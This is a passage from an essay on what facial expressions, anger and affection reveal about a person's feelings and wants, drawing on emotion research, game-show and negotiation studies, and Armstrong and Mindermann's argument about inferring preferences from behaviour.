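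The views conflict less over what an observer can learn. If people scowl to make others back off, and mostly do so when they are angry themselves, then a scowl is still good evidence of anger. *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions* combines the two ideas, arguing that whether an emotion comes with an expression depends on what our ancestors gained and lost by showing it. For example, a parent who looks frightened of a dangerous animal may save her child. Jealousy, envy, regret and pleasure at another person's misfortune appear to have no distinctive facial expression, and there are plausible reasons for keeping them private. Seeing no sign of envy on someone's face is therefore very weak evidence that they aren't envious.

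### How often an emotion produces its expected face

In a typical experiment, researchers try to make people feel a particular emotion, for example with a film clip, and ask them what they felt. They also film the participants' faces, and trained coders record which parts moved. *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) combined the results of such studies for Ekman's six emotions. On average, people showed the full expected expression in 13% of the episodes in which they felt an emotion. Including partial expressions, such as lowered brows without tightened lips, raised the figure to 23%. The correlation between how strongly people said they felt an emotion and how strongly their faces showed it averaged 0.30. Overall, the match was best for disgust and worst for surprise.

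Barrett and colleagues, who used earlier versions of this analysis, report that people made the expected face in 22% of emotional episodes on average. The figures for single emotions ranged from 11% to 35%. Most angry people aren't scowling. Barrett puts the figure for scowling in anger at about 25% in The Times' *Scientists frown at technology’s ability to read facial expressions* (2019), and some summaries put it at 35%, the top of that range.

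Witkower, Rule and Tracy draw the opposite conclusion from the same data in *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023). They point out that the association is up to 1.5 times as large as the average effect in social psychology, and larger than 76% of the effects that earlier meta-analyses in social and personality psychology found.

Part of the disagreement is about what to compare the numbers with. Durán and Fernández-Dols ask whether an emotion produces its expression reliably enough for the expression to count as a signal of it. Witkower and colleagues ask whether emotions and expressions are connected, and how strong the connection is by their field's standards. A correlation of 0.30 is respectable for a theory of what causes expressions, but it doesn't help the novelist's friend much. If feelings and expressions both follow a bell curve, and she picks whichever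 of two people has the stronger expression, that person will also have the stronger feeling about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if she tossed a coin.

The other part concerns which studies to count. Witkower and colleagues object that Durán and Fernández-Dols left out studies that compare the same person at different moments. This is a good objection, because some people have much livelier faces than others. A reserved man may smile only faintly at a joke he finds very funny, while his sister grins at one she finds mildly funny. Comparing the two would suggest that smiles have little to do with amusement, even if each of them always smiles more at a funnier joke. Studies that compare a person's expressions over time could find a much closer match between smiling and amusement. They are also more relevant to friends, who usually know the person whose face they are looking at.

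They also object that the main analysis of happiness left out studies of amusement. Including those studies would probably raise the figure for smiling, since people who find something funny tend to laugh, but it wouldn't change the figure for scowling in anger.

Any such figure also depends on how researchers know what people feel. Barrett and colleagues report that no bodily measurement can identify an emotion. When people get angry, for example, the skin changes that come with sweating can increase, decrease or not happen. Most researchers therefore rely on what participants say they felt. If some participants can tell that a film was supposed to make them angry and so say that it did, their unmoved faces will wrongly count against the theory.

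Studies of athletes test stronger feelings than those produced by laboratory film clips, which a supporter of basic emotion theory could say are too mild to move anybody's face. In two studies of judo fighters who had just won their matches, 8 out of 55 and 25 out of 119 produced a Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks and wrinkles the corners of the eyes. Interacting with the audience predicted these smiles better than the winners' reported happiness did. Olympic medallists similarly smiled when they stood on the podium facing the crowd, but not when they were waiting behind the podium or had turned towards a flag.

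These results support Fridlund's view better than Ekman's, but the medallists' expressions while facing the flag are weak evidence, because athletes may think they ought to look solemn during an anthem. That is a less likely explanation for their expressions while waiting behind the podium. However, nobody measured how happy the medallists were from minute to minute, and some may have been too nervous about the ceremony to enjoy the wait.

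Anger can also show in the voice rather than the face. One research team filmed families at home for four days and studied moments when a child was likely to be angry, such as squabbles with siblings or a parent's refusal. Children raised their voices in 42% of these situations, whined in about 21% and scowled in only 16%. Barrett and colleagues note that a parent can ignore a scowl more easily than a whine. If children choose whatever is most likely to work, as Fridlund's view suggests, someone watching the film without sound would miss most of their anger.

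### How often the face means the emotion

Researchers know much less about how often a scowl means anger than about how often angry people scowl. To find out, they need to record how often people scowl when they aren't angry, and Barrett and colleagues found that most studies don't report this. The low rates of scowling in anger therefore don't show that scowls are poor evidence of anger, since most people may almost never scowl when they aren't angry.

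Many facial expressions may not show the emotions people associate with them. People scowl when they are confused or concentrating. They can also produce a Duchenne smile on purpose, and often do so to show friendliness or submission, though psychologists long regarded it as a spontaneous sign of real happiness.

A 2002 study tested one-year-olds, who are too young to fake an expression out of politeness. When adults held an infant's arm still, which most people would expect to cause anger, 24% of infants made the face thought to show anger and 54% made the one for surprise. When a masked stranger approached, 13% made the face for fear and 37% the one for joy. However, one-year-olds can't say what they feel. Some may have found the mask funny, in which case their faces did show their emotions and the researchers were wrong to label the situation as frightening.

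### Posed and spontaneous faces

Barrett and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of 87 experiments, with more than 22,000 participants, in which researchers showed people photographs of faces and asked which emotion each one expressed. People chose the expected emotion far more often than they would have by guessing. But 95% of the studies used posed faces, and almost all asked people to choose from a short list of words. A participant who thinks a scowling woman looks puzzled can't say so if the list contains only emotions such as anger, fear and sadness.

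People can agree on which emotion a posed face shows without having read anyone's emotion correctly, because the person in the photograph was probably feeling little except a wish to do what the photographer asked.

Cong, Yurdum and colleagues (2025), in *Emotions Are Perceived Differently From Posed and Spontaneous Facial Expressions*, compared the two kinds of expression by filming 40 Dutch and 39 Chinese people. Each person first described occasions when they had felt each of eight emotions, in enough detail for someone else to understand how they had felt. Then they showed, without speaking, how they would express each emotion to someone they knew. For each emotion, they picked the few seconds of each recording that they thought showed it best. The researchers removed the sound and showed the clips to other people, who chose one of the eight emotions for each clip. Across three studies,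 2,408 people judged 1,244 clips.

Guessing would have produced 12.5% correct answers. Dutch viewers watching Dutch faces got 32.5% right for posed clips and 18.7% for spontaneous ones. For Chinese viewers watching Chinese faces, the figures were 40.2% and 18.7%. The results varied a great deal between emotions:

| Emotion | Dutch, posed | Dutch, spontaneous | Chinese, posed | Chinese, spontaneous |
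|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 36.6% | 17.1% | 37.0% | 8.1% |
| Love | 17.2% | 15.5% | 23.8% | 11.1% |
| Joy | 57.4% | 32.3% | 66.8% | 55.9% |

Neither group recognised spontaneous anger reliably, and the Chinese viewers scored below chance. Love was the only emotion that neither group recognised reliably even from posed faces. This may be because love has no distinctive facial expression. A woman talking about someone she loves may look happy, worried or close to tears, depending on what has happened to that person.

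People recognised negative emotions more easily than positive ones when the expressions were posed, but less easily when they were spontaneous. Cong and colleagues suggest that people may tone down negative feelings when they tell others about them. The speakers did report feeling positive emotions more strongly than negative ones as they told their stories.

The study probably underestimates how well people read anger in daily life. The speakers were recalling past emotions, which they rated as weaker during the telling (5.6 out of 10 for Dutch speakers and 6.7 for Chinese speakers) than during the original events (8.0 and 8.4). Some were talking in the clips they chose, and speech can hide other facial movements. A speaker's face may also show what she thinks of the event now, as when she laughs about a quarrel that made her furious at the time. The speakers were also telling their stories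 to an experimenter, so their expressions were less private than the word "spontaneous" suggests.

Still, the same people made both kinds of face in the same room, so differences between the performers or the cameras can't explain why posed faces were easier to read. One likely reason is that posed faces are more exaggerated. Another is that someone posing anger is trying to be understood, so she makes the face she expects others to read as anger. People seem to learn these poses partly by seeing them. Barrett and colleagues report that people born blind move their faces during emotions much as sighted people do, but produce the standard faces for negative emotions less reliably on request.

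Even professional actors don't always follow the standard patterns when they pose emotions. Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues (2021), in *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, analysed 604 photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios, such as a biker coming out of a bar just as someone in a Porsche reverses into his gleaming Harley. Other people rated which of 13 emotions each scenario would evoke, and coders recorded the actors' facial movements. Only fear, happiness and surprise had expressions that were even moderately consistent and specific to the emotion. However, the photographs came from two art books, and a photographer choosing pictures for a book may well prefer unusual expressions to predictable ones.

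### Culture

The best early evidence that people everywhere share the same expressions comes from Ekman's work in Papua New Guinea. He asked members of the Fore, a remote people, to make the face they would make if they were the person in a short story. American students guessed the emotion from six options. They chose the intended answer 73% of the time for happiness, 68% for sadness, 51% for anger and 46% for disgust. For surprise and fear, they did little or no better than chance.

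That is a substantial overlap between two groups with very different lives. But these faces were also posed, so they show what the Fore thought an angry face looks like more than how their faces moved when they were angry. In their 2019 review, Barrett and colleagues found no study that had systematically measured spontaneous expressions during emotional events in a small, remote society.

More recent studies of how people in such societies read faces have found less agreement. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea see a threat to attack in the wide-eyed, gasping face that Ekman associated with fear. In a study of the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, participants listened to a story about an emotion and then chose which of two faces matched it. They did better than chance only when one face looked pleasant and the other unpleasant. When they named faces in their own words, 65% called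 the scowling face angry, but they often used the same word for other unpleasant faces (frowning, nose-wrinkled and gasping), so the 65% alone does not show that they recognise a distinct face of anger.

Some people also don't treat faces as evidence of feelings. Hadza participants and the Himba of Namibia were more likely than Westerners to describe what a person was doing, saying, for example, that someone with wide eyes was looking at something.

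Dutch and Chinese viewers' accuracy depended much more on whether an expression was posed than on which of the two countries the face came from. In their third study, Cong and colleagues showed 1,500 people clips from both countries. Viewers identified the emotion in 33.6% of posed clips when the faces came from their own country and 32.0% when they came from the other. For spontaneous clips, the figures were 24.3% and 23.7%. The researchers had removed clips that people from the same country could not recognise, so the scores for spontaneous faces are higher than an ordinary selection would give. Dutch and Chinese city-dwellers also watch many of the same films, so this small difference doesn't show how well a Dutch person would recognise emotions among the Hadza.

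### The same face in different situations

In *Context Reconsidered*, Barrett uses a close-up photograph of a woman whose face, seen by itself, doesn't look triumphant. The full photograph shows Serena Williams, who has just beaten her sister Venus in the quarter-finals of the 2008 US Open, and the same expression immediately looks different. This example is hand-picked, and a photograph captures a fraction of a second that a spectator would have seen as part of a longer movement. But experiments show the same effect. After hearing suitable stories, people described a person with a scowling face as "determined" or "puzzled" and saw a gasping face as "pained". Le Mau and colleagues likewise found that people read different emotions in the actors' faces depending on whether they also saw the scenario.

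A smile can have opposite effects, depending on what it follows. In one experiment, people played a game against a computer-animated character, in which each player could cooperate or try to gain at the other's expense. The character always followed the same strategy, but people cooperated more when it smiled after cooperating than when it smiled after taking advantage of them. They evidently read the first smile as friendly and the second as gloating.

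But adults don't always take the situation into account. Researchers put scowling faces on pictures of bodies whose situation suggested another emotion, such as a person holding a dirty nappy. Children aged 4 to 12 looked back and forth between face and body before deciding what the person felt. Adults looked mainly at the face and judged the emotion from the face alone.

Ben is only three times as likely to scowl when he is angry as when he is not (a likelihood ratio of 3), so how much a scowl reveals depends heavily on how likely he was to be angry already. Suppose another driver has just scraped his car, which makes him angry half the time. A scowl then raises the probability that he is angry from 50% to 75%. If he is doing a crossword, which makes him angry 1% of the time, the same scowl raises it only to about 3%. Even that is too high if crosswords make him scowl with concentration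 more than other activities do.

The novelist's friend is in a better position than the people who watched Cong and colleagues' silent clips. She knows she has just asked an awkward question, and after ten years she should know whether he makes the same face when he reads a menu.

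## What anger and affection show about a person's wants

Suppose the novelist's friend has read his face correctly, and her question about chapter one has made him angry. His anger may be a sign that he cares about the novel, since people seldom get angry about things that don't matter to them. But he could also be angry because she asked in front of his colleagues, or because he heard the question as an accusation.

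### An argument about anger

Scott Alexander used similar reasoning in his 2011 essay, which compared a dieter who wants a cookie with Timmy, a boy who wants to be an astronaut. If someone takes the cookie away and distracts the dieter until she forgets it, she won't be upset later about missing it. If someone distracts Timmy so that he misses the deadline for astronaut school, he will be angry when he finds out. Alexander took this as one sign that Timmy has a real goal, while the dieter has only an urge.

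A reader objected that an imaginary machine that wanted only paperclips wouldn't get angry if an exploding star destroyed some of its factories. The reader thought anger was probably just a signal, and showed only that the angry person consciously holds or approves of the goal.

One reply was that nobody would be angry with a star, because anger is a response to losses that another agent caused. Another was that the machine might well give up paperclips to take revenge, if this deterred thieves and so left it with more in the end.

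The economist Robert Frank had made a similar point about people in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). In his example, Smith wants Jones's $200 briefcase, and Jones would lose $300 in earnings by taking a thief to court. If Jones thinks only about money, he will let the theft go, so Smith can steal it safely. If Jones is the sort of man who would be too angry to weigh the loss, Smith will leave the briefcase alone.

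On this account, anger can be a signal and still depend on what someone wants. The machine would take revenge only over paperclips and whatever it needed to make them, so its enemies could learn what it valued. They would find it harder to learn how much it valued these things, just as someone who saw Jones give up $300 to recover a $200 briefcase would overestimate how much he wanted the briefcase.

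The reader who objected was probably wrong that anger reveals only conscious goals. A father may say that he doesn't care who wins at Monopoly and then snap at his daughter for buying the last station. His anger is better evidence of what he wants than his claim not to care. But anger doesn't separate goals from urges as neatly as Alexander suggests. The dieter might be furious if someone snatched the cookie as she was about to eat it, and a drinker may shout at his wife for pouring away his whisky and thank her a week later. Alexander's test works better for anger that comes after the craving has passed.

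People can also want something badly and not get angry when they lose it. Roseman (2018), in *Functions of Anger in the Emotion System*, argues that people typically get angry when something unwanted happens, another person has caused it, and they feel they can do something about it. If a storm had kept Timmy from applying, he would probably have been sad, though he would have wanted to go to space just as much. In a study Roseman cites, people who judged something unfair had a 21% chance of feeling angry, which rose to 39% when the event was also unpleasant and somebody else was responsible. A calm response to unfair treatment is therefore weak evidence that someone doesn't mind it.

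### Anger as a demand for better treatment

Sell, Sznycer and colleagues (2017) argue in *The grammar of anger* that angry people want better treatment and that anger evolved as a way to bargain for it. According to their recalibrational theory, people get angry when someone's behaviour suggests that he gives their welfare too little weight compared with his own, and their anger puts pressure on him to give it more. The implied threat between friends is to be less helpful unless the other person shows more consideration, while between people who don't cooperate it is to do harm.

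The theory measures this weight by the trades a person will make. Let w be the weight a man gives to a woman's welfare, so that w is 1 if he minds a cost to her as much as the same cost to himself, and 0 if he doesn't mind it at all. He will take a benefit B for himself at a cost C to her only if B is at least wC. So if he knowingly does it,

w ≤ B / C

If a man takes a benefit of 10 knowing that a woman will lose 40 as a result, he weighs her welfare at no more than 10/40 = 0.25 times his own. He may weigh it much less, since a man who cared nothing about her would do the same.

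Whether she gets angry depends on the weight she expects. If she is his sister and expects at least 0.5, he has given her less weight than she expects, but the same act doesn't prove that he undervalues a stranger who expects 0.1. If the benefit to him had been 30, w could be as high as 0.75, so even his sister would have no clear grounds for anger, although she would have lost just as much.

The Center for Evolutionary Psychology's *The design and evolved function of anger* gives the example of a woman whose friend ruins her silk scarf. The owner should feel little or no anger if the friend used it as a tourniquet to stop her child bleeding to death, but will probably be furious if the friend wiped ketchup off her face with it because she was too lazy to reach for a napkin.

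Sell and colleagues tested predictions of this kind in 23 experiments in the United States, Australia, Romania, India, Turkey and villages of the Shuar, who hunt and farm in the Ecuadorian Amazon. In one story, a classmate pushes in front of the reader at a payphone, and the reader misses a bus. The call saves the classmate's winning lottery ticket, worth $1,000 in one version and $5 in the other. In all five countries where people read this story, they were angrier when the ticket was worth $5. The difference ranged from 0.39 standard deviations in Romania to 1.15 in the United States.

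Shuar participants heard about a visitor who borrowed a cooking pot or a chainsaw without asking. Women's anger fell further if the borrower had needed the pot to brew a drink for the president of the Shuar Federation than if she had needed it to brew one for her husband. Men's anger didn't clearly depend on whether the visitor had cut firewood or cleared a tree blocking his way home. The researchers suspect that they underestimated the importance of firewood, which the Shuar need for cooking. This explanation is plausible, but they came up with it after seeing the result and didn't go back to ask the participants.

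In another story, a prankster puts a slug (a cockroach in the Romanian version) in the reader's lunch. People were much angrier if he had known whose lunch it was. In the remaining experiments, people chose what they would say to someone they had angered, or said which excuses would calm their own anger. Offenders wanted to say that the harm was small, that they had gained a lot, or that they hadn't known whom they were hurting, and victims said the same excuses would calm them.

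These results are hard to explain if people simply get angry about unequal outcomes. In that case, a classmate who saves $1,000 should cause more anger than one who saves $5, because he ends up further ahead of the person who missed the bus.

However, participants in these experiments imagined an event and predicted their own feelings. Nisbett and Bellows found that people's reports about what influences them can closely match outsiders' guesses and still be wrong, so the results may partly show what people in six cultures believe about anger. The theory also has some support from research on real anger. Sell and colleagues cite evidence that a sincere apology is the best way to defuse it, even without compensation, which makes sense if angry people want better treatment in future.

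The theory also implies that anger depends on power, because someone who can do others a lot of good or harm can demand more from them. The Center for Evolutionary Psychology reports that stronger men and more attractive women get angry more easily and feel entitled to better treatment. If so, anyone who judges people's wants by their anger will give too much weight to what powerful people want. A cleaner who never complains about her manager's rudeness may mind it as much as a surgeon who would shout at him.

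### What would calm him down

Suppose the novelist's friend writes a shopping list on the back of twenty handwritten pages from his kitchen table and later throws them away. When he finds out, he shouts at her. He may want the pages back, want her to take his writing seriously, or want her to be more careful with his things.

She can't tell which from the shouting, but she can learn something from what calms him down. If he mainly minds losing the pages, he should feel better when he remembers that he has a photocopy. If he minds the disrespect, the photocopy won't help much, but he may calm down when he learns that the pages were lying upside down and she took them for scrap paper. If he is thinking about the future, he will want a promise even after he has the photocopy and the explanation.

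Only anger about the lost pages gives much evidence of whether he wants to write. A man who doesn't want to write a novel may still want his friends to treat him as a novelist, and he could shout just as loudly if they didn't.

An angry person can also want things that conflict. Sell and colleagues describe a man whose wife discovers his infidelity. If he says that the other woman was very beautiful, he suggests that he was strongly tempted, but also that he might leave. If he says that she meant nothing to him, he seems less likely to leave, but he has hurt his wife for almost nothing. His wife wants him to stay and also wants him not to hurt her lightly, so either excuse may make her angrier.

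One of Roseman's research participants was still angry with a man who had thrown him out as a child. He wanted the man to accept responsibility and to suffer, but he didn't want him in his life. The last wish fits the recalibrational theory badly, since nobody needs better treatment from a person they never intend to see again. A supporter could answer that anger evolved in small groups, where people could seldom avoid each other for good. That may be true, but it makes the theory harder to test, because the theory can then explain even anger that has no prospect of improving anything.

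Angry people can also be mistaken about what is bothering them. In an example from *Generalized Hangriness*, Angie rants about badly documented software after fighting with it for three hours. The software may well be bad, but she wouldn't usually get so worked up, and when someone asks what is going on, she realises she is tired. She needs a nap, but a colleague who took her anger at face value would offer her better software.

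### Feigned anger

If anger gets people better treatment, they have a reason to fake it. Psychologists have studied this mostly in negotiations. In a 2004 experiment by Gerben van Kleef, Carsten De Dreu and Antony Manstead, people sold mobile phones to a buyer over a computer network. The buyer was really a program that sent ready-made messages expressing emotions. Sellers made larger concessions when the messages were angry than when they were happy, apparently because they took the fake anger as a sign that the buyer could concede less.

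People seem to know that showing anger can benefit them. Eduardo Andrade and Teck-Hua Ho (2009) found that participants in a money-sharing game exaggerated their anger when the person dividing the money would see their report. A private report is therefore better evidence of how angry someone is.

But faking anger can backfire. Stéphane Côté, Ivona Hideg and van Kleef (2013) compared negotiators who only put on an angry face with negotiators who worked themselves up until they felt angry. People demanded more from the pretenders than from someone calm, because they trusted the pretenders less. They demanded less from the negotiators who felt angry, because those negotiators seemed tough.

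The failure of people who fake anger helps keep displays of anger honest, at least face to face. Anger that people have worked up in themselves is harder for an observer to interpret, because it is sincere but doesn't show how much they wanted the thing beforehand. A customer who thinks about past bad meals before complaining about his soup may be truly angry without caring much about the soup.

It also matters whom people get angry with. Marwan Sinaceur and Larissa Tiedens (2006) found that anger won concessions mainly from people who had poor alternatives to a deal. Suppose a tenant shouts at a landlord who can't find another tenant, but is charming to one with a waiting list. He may want a lower rent just as much in both cases, but expect anger to work only on the first landlord.

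### Affection and credible promises

Frank thought love could solve a problem similar to the one Jones's temper solves. Suppose a man must leave his job and move abroad to live with a woman. If she has chosen him only because he is the best partner available, she will leave him when a better one appears, and if he knows this, he would be foolish to move. If she loves him in particular, she is much less likely to leave for someone richer or better looking. He can believe her promise to stay because her feelings stop her from constantly reconsidering it.

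But this works only if he can tell that she loves him. Frank argued that he often can, because people have poor control over some of the muscle movements and other bodily changes that show what they feel. This would make the signs of love a costly signal, like the novelist's Saturday class.

The weak point is that anyone who could imitate the signs of love would get the benefits of trust without being faithful. Frank accepted this and argued that honest people and imitators could exist side by side. Suppose two people who keep their promises gain 4 each, while two cheats gain 2 each. When a cheat meets an honest partner, the cheat gains 6 and the partner gains nothing. Suppose also that anyone can give up 1 to find out whether a partner is honest.

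An honest person who always checks whether partners are honest ends up with 4 − 1 = 3. One who never checks gets 4 only when the partner is honest, so the average gain is 4h, where h is the share of people who are honest. Checking is therefore worthwhile if h is below 75%. Honest people then avoid the cheats, who are left with each other and gain only 2, so cheating becomes rarer. Once h rises above 75%, people stop checking, and cheats do better than honest people again. The share of honest people therefore tends to settle at about 75%.

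In such a world, a show of affection is good evidence but never proof. Affection can also become only so trustworthy, because people who trust everyone make it easier for imitators to succeed.

Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan (1993) tested whether people can tell who will cheat. Students talked in small groups for half an hour and then played a game in which each could privately cooperate or cheat. About 74% cooperated. When students predicted that someone would cooperate, they were right 81% of the time, only slightly better than if they had assumed everyone would. When they predicted that someone would cheat, they were right 57% of the time, although only 26% cheated overall. This suggests that a bad impression of someone is more informative than a good one. It doesn't show that faces revealed who would cheat, because students could also go by what people had said.

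### When affection costs something or nobody sees it

Sell and colleagues' w, the weight a person puts on someone else's welfare, can also help to measure affection. If a woman gives up something worth c to her so that her friend can gain b, and she gets nothing else out of it, her w for that friend is at least c/b. For example, if she gives up a Saturday worth 10 to her to help her friend move, and the help is worth 40 to the friend, w is at least 0.25. A kind act therefore sets a minimum for w, whereas a harmful act sets a maximum.

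But suppose other people will admire her for helping, and their admiration is worth 8 to her. Her net loss from helping is then only 2, and the minimum falls to 2/40 = 0.05. A sacrifice that nobody notices is therefore much better evidence of affection than the same sacrifice made in front of others.

Several different things can make a person act warmly, and they have different effects when affection becomes expensive or nobody is there to see it:

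| Source of the warmth | What the person wants | If it becomes costly | If nobody will know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love | The other person's company, welfare or both | It usually lasts | It lasts |
| Gratitude | To return a kindness | It lasts until the debt feels paid | It often lasts |
| Politeness | To follow the rules and avoid offence | It shrinks to what manners require | It mostly stops |
| Habit | Perhaps nothing at that moment | It stops once the cost makes the person think | It lasts |
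| Flattery | Something the other person can give | It stops when the cost exceeds the likely reward | It stops |

A nephew who visits his rich aunt every Sunday might do so out of flattery, politeness, gratitude or habit. If he stops coming when she loses her money, he was most likely flattering her. If he still comes but starts leaving after twenty minutes, he may be polite. If she once paid for his education, he may be grateful. On Sell and colleagues' account, gratitude makes people give more weight to the interests of someone who has treated them better than they expected. If he drives to her house on a Sunday when he knows she is away, he is acting out of habit.

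People can also fail these tests for reasons that have nothing to do with affection. A nephew with two jobs may love his aunt but never have time to visit. Observers also seldom see what people do when they think nobody is looking. The aunt might learn only by accident, from a neighbour, that her nephew has been quietly paying her heating bill.

Even real love doesn't show everything a person wants for someone they love. A father who loves his daughter may want her to take a job abroad because it would be good for her, or to turn it down because he would miss her. He may cry at the airport either way, so his tears don't show which he wanted.

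A kindness does not always show affection. The Center for Evolutionary Psychology notes that people can even get angry about a benefit if they notice that the other person gave it only to avoid being worse off himself. A mother may be hurt to learn that her son visited her only because the garage next door was repairing his car.

### Tears of joy and the wish to squeeze

Sometimes a person's expression looks like the opposite of what they feel. People cry at weddings, or say through gritted teeth that a baby is so cute they could eat it up. Oriana Aragón, Margaret Clark and colleagues (2015) call these dimorphous expressions, meaning that one feeling appears in two forms. They found that people who looked at photographs of especially cute babies felt stronger urges both to care for them and to pinch or squeeze them. People who cried at happy events were also more likely to want to pinch a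 baby's cheeks.

People who say this don't want to hurt the baby. Aragón and colleagues suggest that the fierce expression helps people recover from a strong feeling, and those who reacted more fiercely calmed down more over the next few minutes. If that is right, the urge to squeeze is a sign of affection, but someone who saw only the gritted teeth would mistake it for hostility.

The way a person expresses an emotion may still show what they want to do next. In later work, Aragón and the psychologist John Bargh found that people who see someone cry with joy think she wants to pause and take in the moment. If she clenches her fists and roars, they think she wants to keep going. When a runner wins a heat, her coach could reasonably guess from her reaction whether to let her rest or talk about the final.

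Observers can't read emotional displays without knowing what has happened. Houlihan, Ong and colleagues (2022), in *Reasoning about the antecedents of emotions*, cite studies in which people who saw only spontaneous facial expressions couldn't tell whether someone was reacting to a relative's unexpected return from military service or to a terrorist attack they had just witnessed.

### Working back from a reaction to a wish

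An observer who knows what happened can ask which wishes would explain a person's reaction. *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind* calls this reverse appraisal. Happiness suggests that the person wanted the outcome, and surprise suggests that he didn't expect it.

Suppose the novelist has signed up for an evening class in writing, and his friend thinks there is a 50% chance that he wants to go. She tells him that the class is off, and he looks relieved. If he would look relieved 10% of the time when he wanted to go and 60% of the time when he didn't, then

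P(wanted to go, given relief) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.05 / 0.35 ≈ 14%

But he might also look relieved because he believes a better class starts next week. To learn what he wants from his reactions, she has to consider his beliefs too, as she would with his choices.

Children learn early to infer some wants from emotional reactions. According to Wu, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Rational Inference of Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Expressions*, toddlers of 18 months can tell from an adult's reactions that she likes a food they don't like themselves, but babies of 14 months can't. Children find beliefs harder to infer. Wu and Schulz (2017), in *Inferring Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Reactions to Anticipated and Observed Events*, studied 122 children with an average age of five. When a character's expression was the same before and after the outcome, whether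 happy or unhappy, the children could work out what she wanted, but not consistently what she had believed.

Wu and colleagues found a similar difference in adults. If a woman watching a penalty kick looks worried as the ball leaves the player's foot and delighted when it misses, she evidently wanted a miss and expected a goal. Someone who sees only her delight can tell what she wanted, but will find it harder to tell what she expected. In the experiments, people could infer the characters' desires whether they saw one reaction or both, but they were better at inferring beliefs when they saw both.

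They also struggled to infer a character's beliefs when the character had caused the outcome by doing something unlikely. Suppose a man wants coffee, thinks a jar contains tea and opens it anyway. Observers who assume people act sensibly will conclude that he expected coffee, even if his face suggests otherwise.

Wu and colleagues built a model that predicts how a person with particular beliefs and desires would act and react, then works backwards from her actions and expression to infer what she believes and wants. The model's answers correlated with people's judgements at 0.95 or higher, so it describes very well how people reason about others in simple situations. The correlation doesn't show that people would be equally good at working out the desires of real people, who may hide their feelings or want several things at once.

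Houlihan and colleagues ran a harder test using the British game show *Golden Balls*, in which two players each secretly choose to split or steal a jackpot. If both split, they share it. If only one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, they get nothing. The researchers showed 93 people silent five-second clips of 88 players learning the result, with equal numbers for each of the four possible outcomes. Viewers guessed the outcome correctly 36.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

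They did best when both players had split, getting 54.1% right. When both had stolen, they got only 15.9% right, well below chance, and did even worse when they were confident. They usually thought these players, who had just lost everything, had shared the jackpot. One possible reason is that players who have caught each other cheating laugh about it.

To find out how viewers reached their guesses, Houlihan and colleagues asked other people which emotions they would expect after each outcome, and another group which emotions they saw in the clips. Their model picked the outcomes whose expected emotions best matched those seen in the clips. It was right 33.9% of the time and made much the same mistakes as the viewers. So people seem to interpret faces using a theory about how others feel, and to make consistent mistakes when that theory is wrong.

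These viewers had to guess what had happened from players' faces. In Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2023), *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, observers instead read whether a player had split or stolen and judged what the player wanted. They thought that a player who split cared less about money than one who stole, and more about not taking advantage of the other player. They also thought he cared more about having the audience believe this. The researchers' model produced very similar judgements, and it had to include these social wishes as well as the wish for money to predict the emotions people expected players to feel.

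The researchers compared the model only with the observers, so we don't know how often either was right about what the players wanted. A man who splits the jackpot and smiles when his opponent does the same may have wanted a fair result, half the money, or to look fair to a television audience. Any of these would give him reason to look delighted.

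## What an outside observer can and cannot infer

Watching a *Golden Balls* player for longer would not necessarily have shown what he wanted, because very different wants can produce the same behaviour.

Take a woman who says she is on a diet and eats a slice of cake every evening. A friend could explain this in at least three ways:

- She wants cake more than she wants to be thin, and she chooses well.
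- She wants to be thin more than she wants cake, and she chooses badly.
- She eats cake at nine o'clock out of habit, and wants neither.

All three explanations predict that she will eat cake tomorrow, so watching her for another month won't help. Her friend could learn more by changing something. If he swapped the cake for a stale one and she finished it as usual, habit would seem more likely. If she asked him to take the cake away, he might conclude that she wanted to be thin. These are sensible tests, but he can interpret the results only because he already has ideas about how habits and wants affect what people do.

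### Goals and ways of pursuing them

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) worked out how much an observer's inferences depend on such ideas. They wrote for researchers who want computers to learn people's goals by watching them (inverse reinforcement learning), but their result also applies to human observers.

They treat behaviour as the joint product of a reward function, which says how much a person wants each thing, and a "planner", which turns those wants into acts. The planner includes all the person's reasoning, biases and mistakes. If R is the reward function, p the planner and π the behaviour, then

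π = p(R)

An observer sees only π. Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that she knows what the person would do in every possible situation. Even then, she can't rule out any reward function R, because some planner would turn R into the observed behaviour, even if it is only one that ignores R and produces the same acts regardless.

The dieter's three explanations are a small example:

| Value of cake | Value of no cake | How she chooses | What she does |
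|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Picks what she wants most | Eats cake |
| 0 | 1 | Picks what she wants least | Eats cake |
| 0 | 0 | Eats cake regardless | Eats cake |

The woman in the middle row is perverse, but no experiment could expose her. For any planner p, define an opposite planner −p that handles each reward function as p would handle its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

−p(−R) = p(R)

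For every account of what a person wants, another account with the opposite wants fits the same behaviour. If a woman's local baker closes, she may walk two miles to the next one because she loves cake, or because going there is what she wants least and she always defeats her own aims. Asking her doesn't settle the question by itself, because her answer is also behaviour, and if she defeats all her aims, she would also defeat her aim of answering truthfully.

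Researchers already knew that behaviour doesn't fully reveal a reward function. Doubling every number in the function leaves behaviour unchanged, but this is harmless because the ranking of options stays the same. It is more serious for anyone who wants to help when the same behaviour fits opposite reward functions. Suppose the friend must decide whether to bring cake, and that the right decision is worth 1 to the woman and the wrong one −1. Whichever he chooses, he may leave her 2 worse off than she could have been. If he tosses a coin, she gets 0 on average, which is 1 worse than the best result, and he can't guarantee anything better. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof that someone who knows nothing about the reward function always risks at least half the greatest possible loss.

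### Why the simplest explanation doesn't win

The perverse woman may seem far-fetched, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that her friend can't rule her out by choosing the simplest explanation that fits either. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would generate its planner and reward function.

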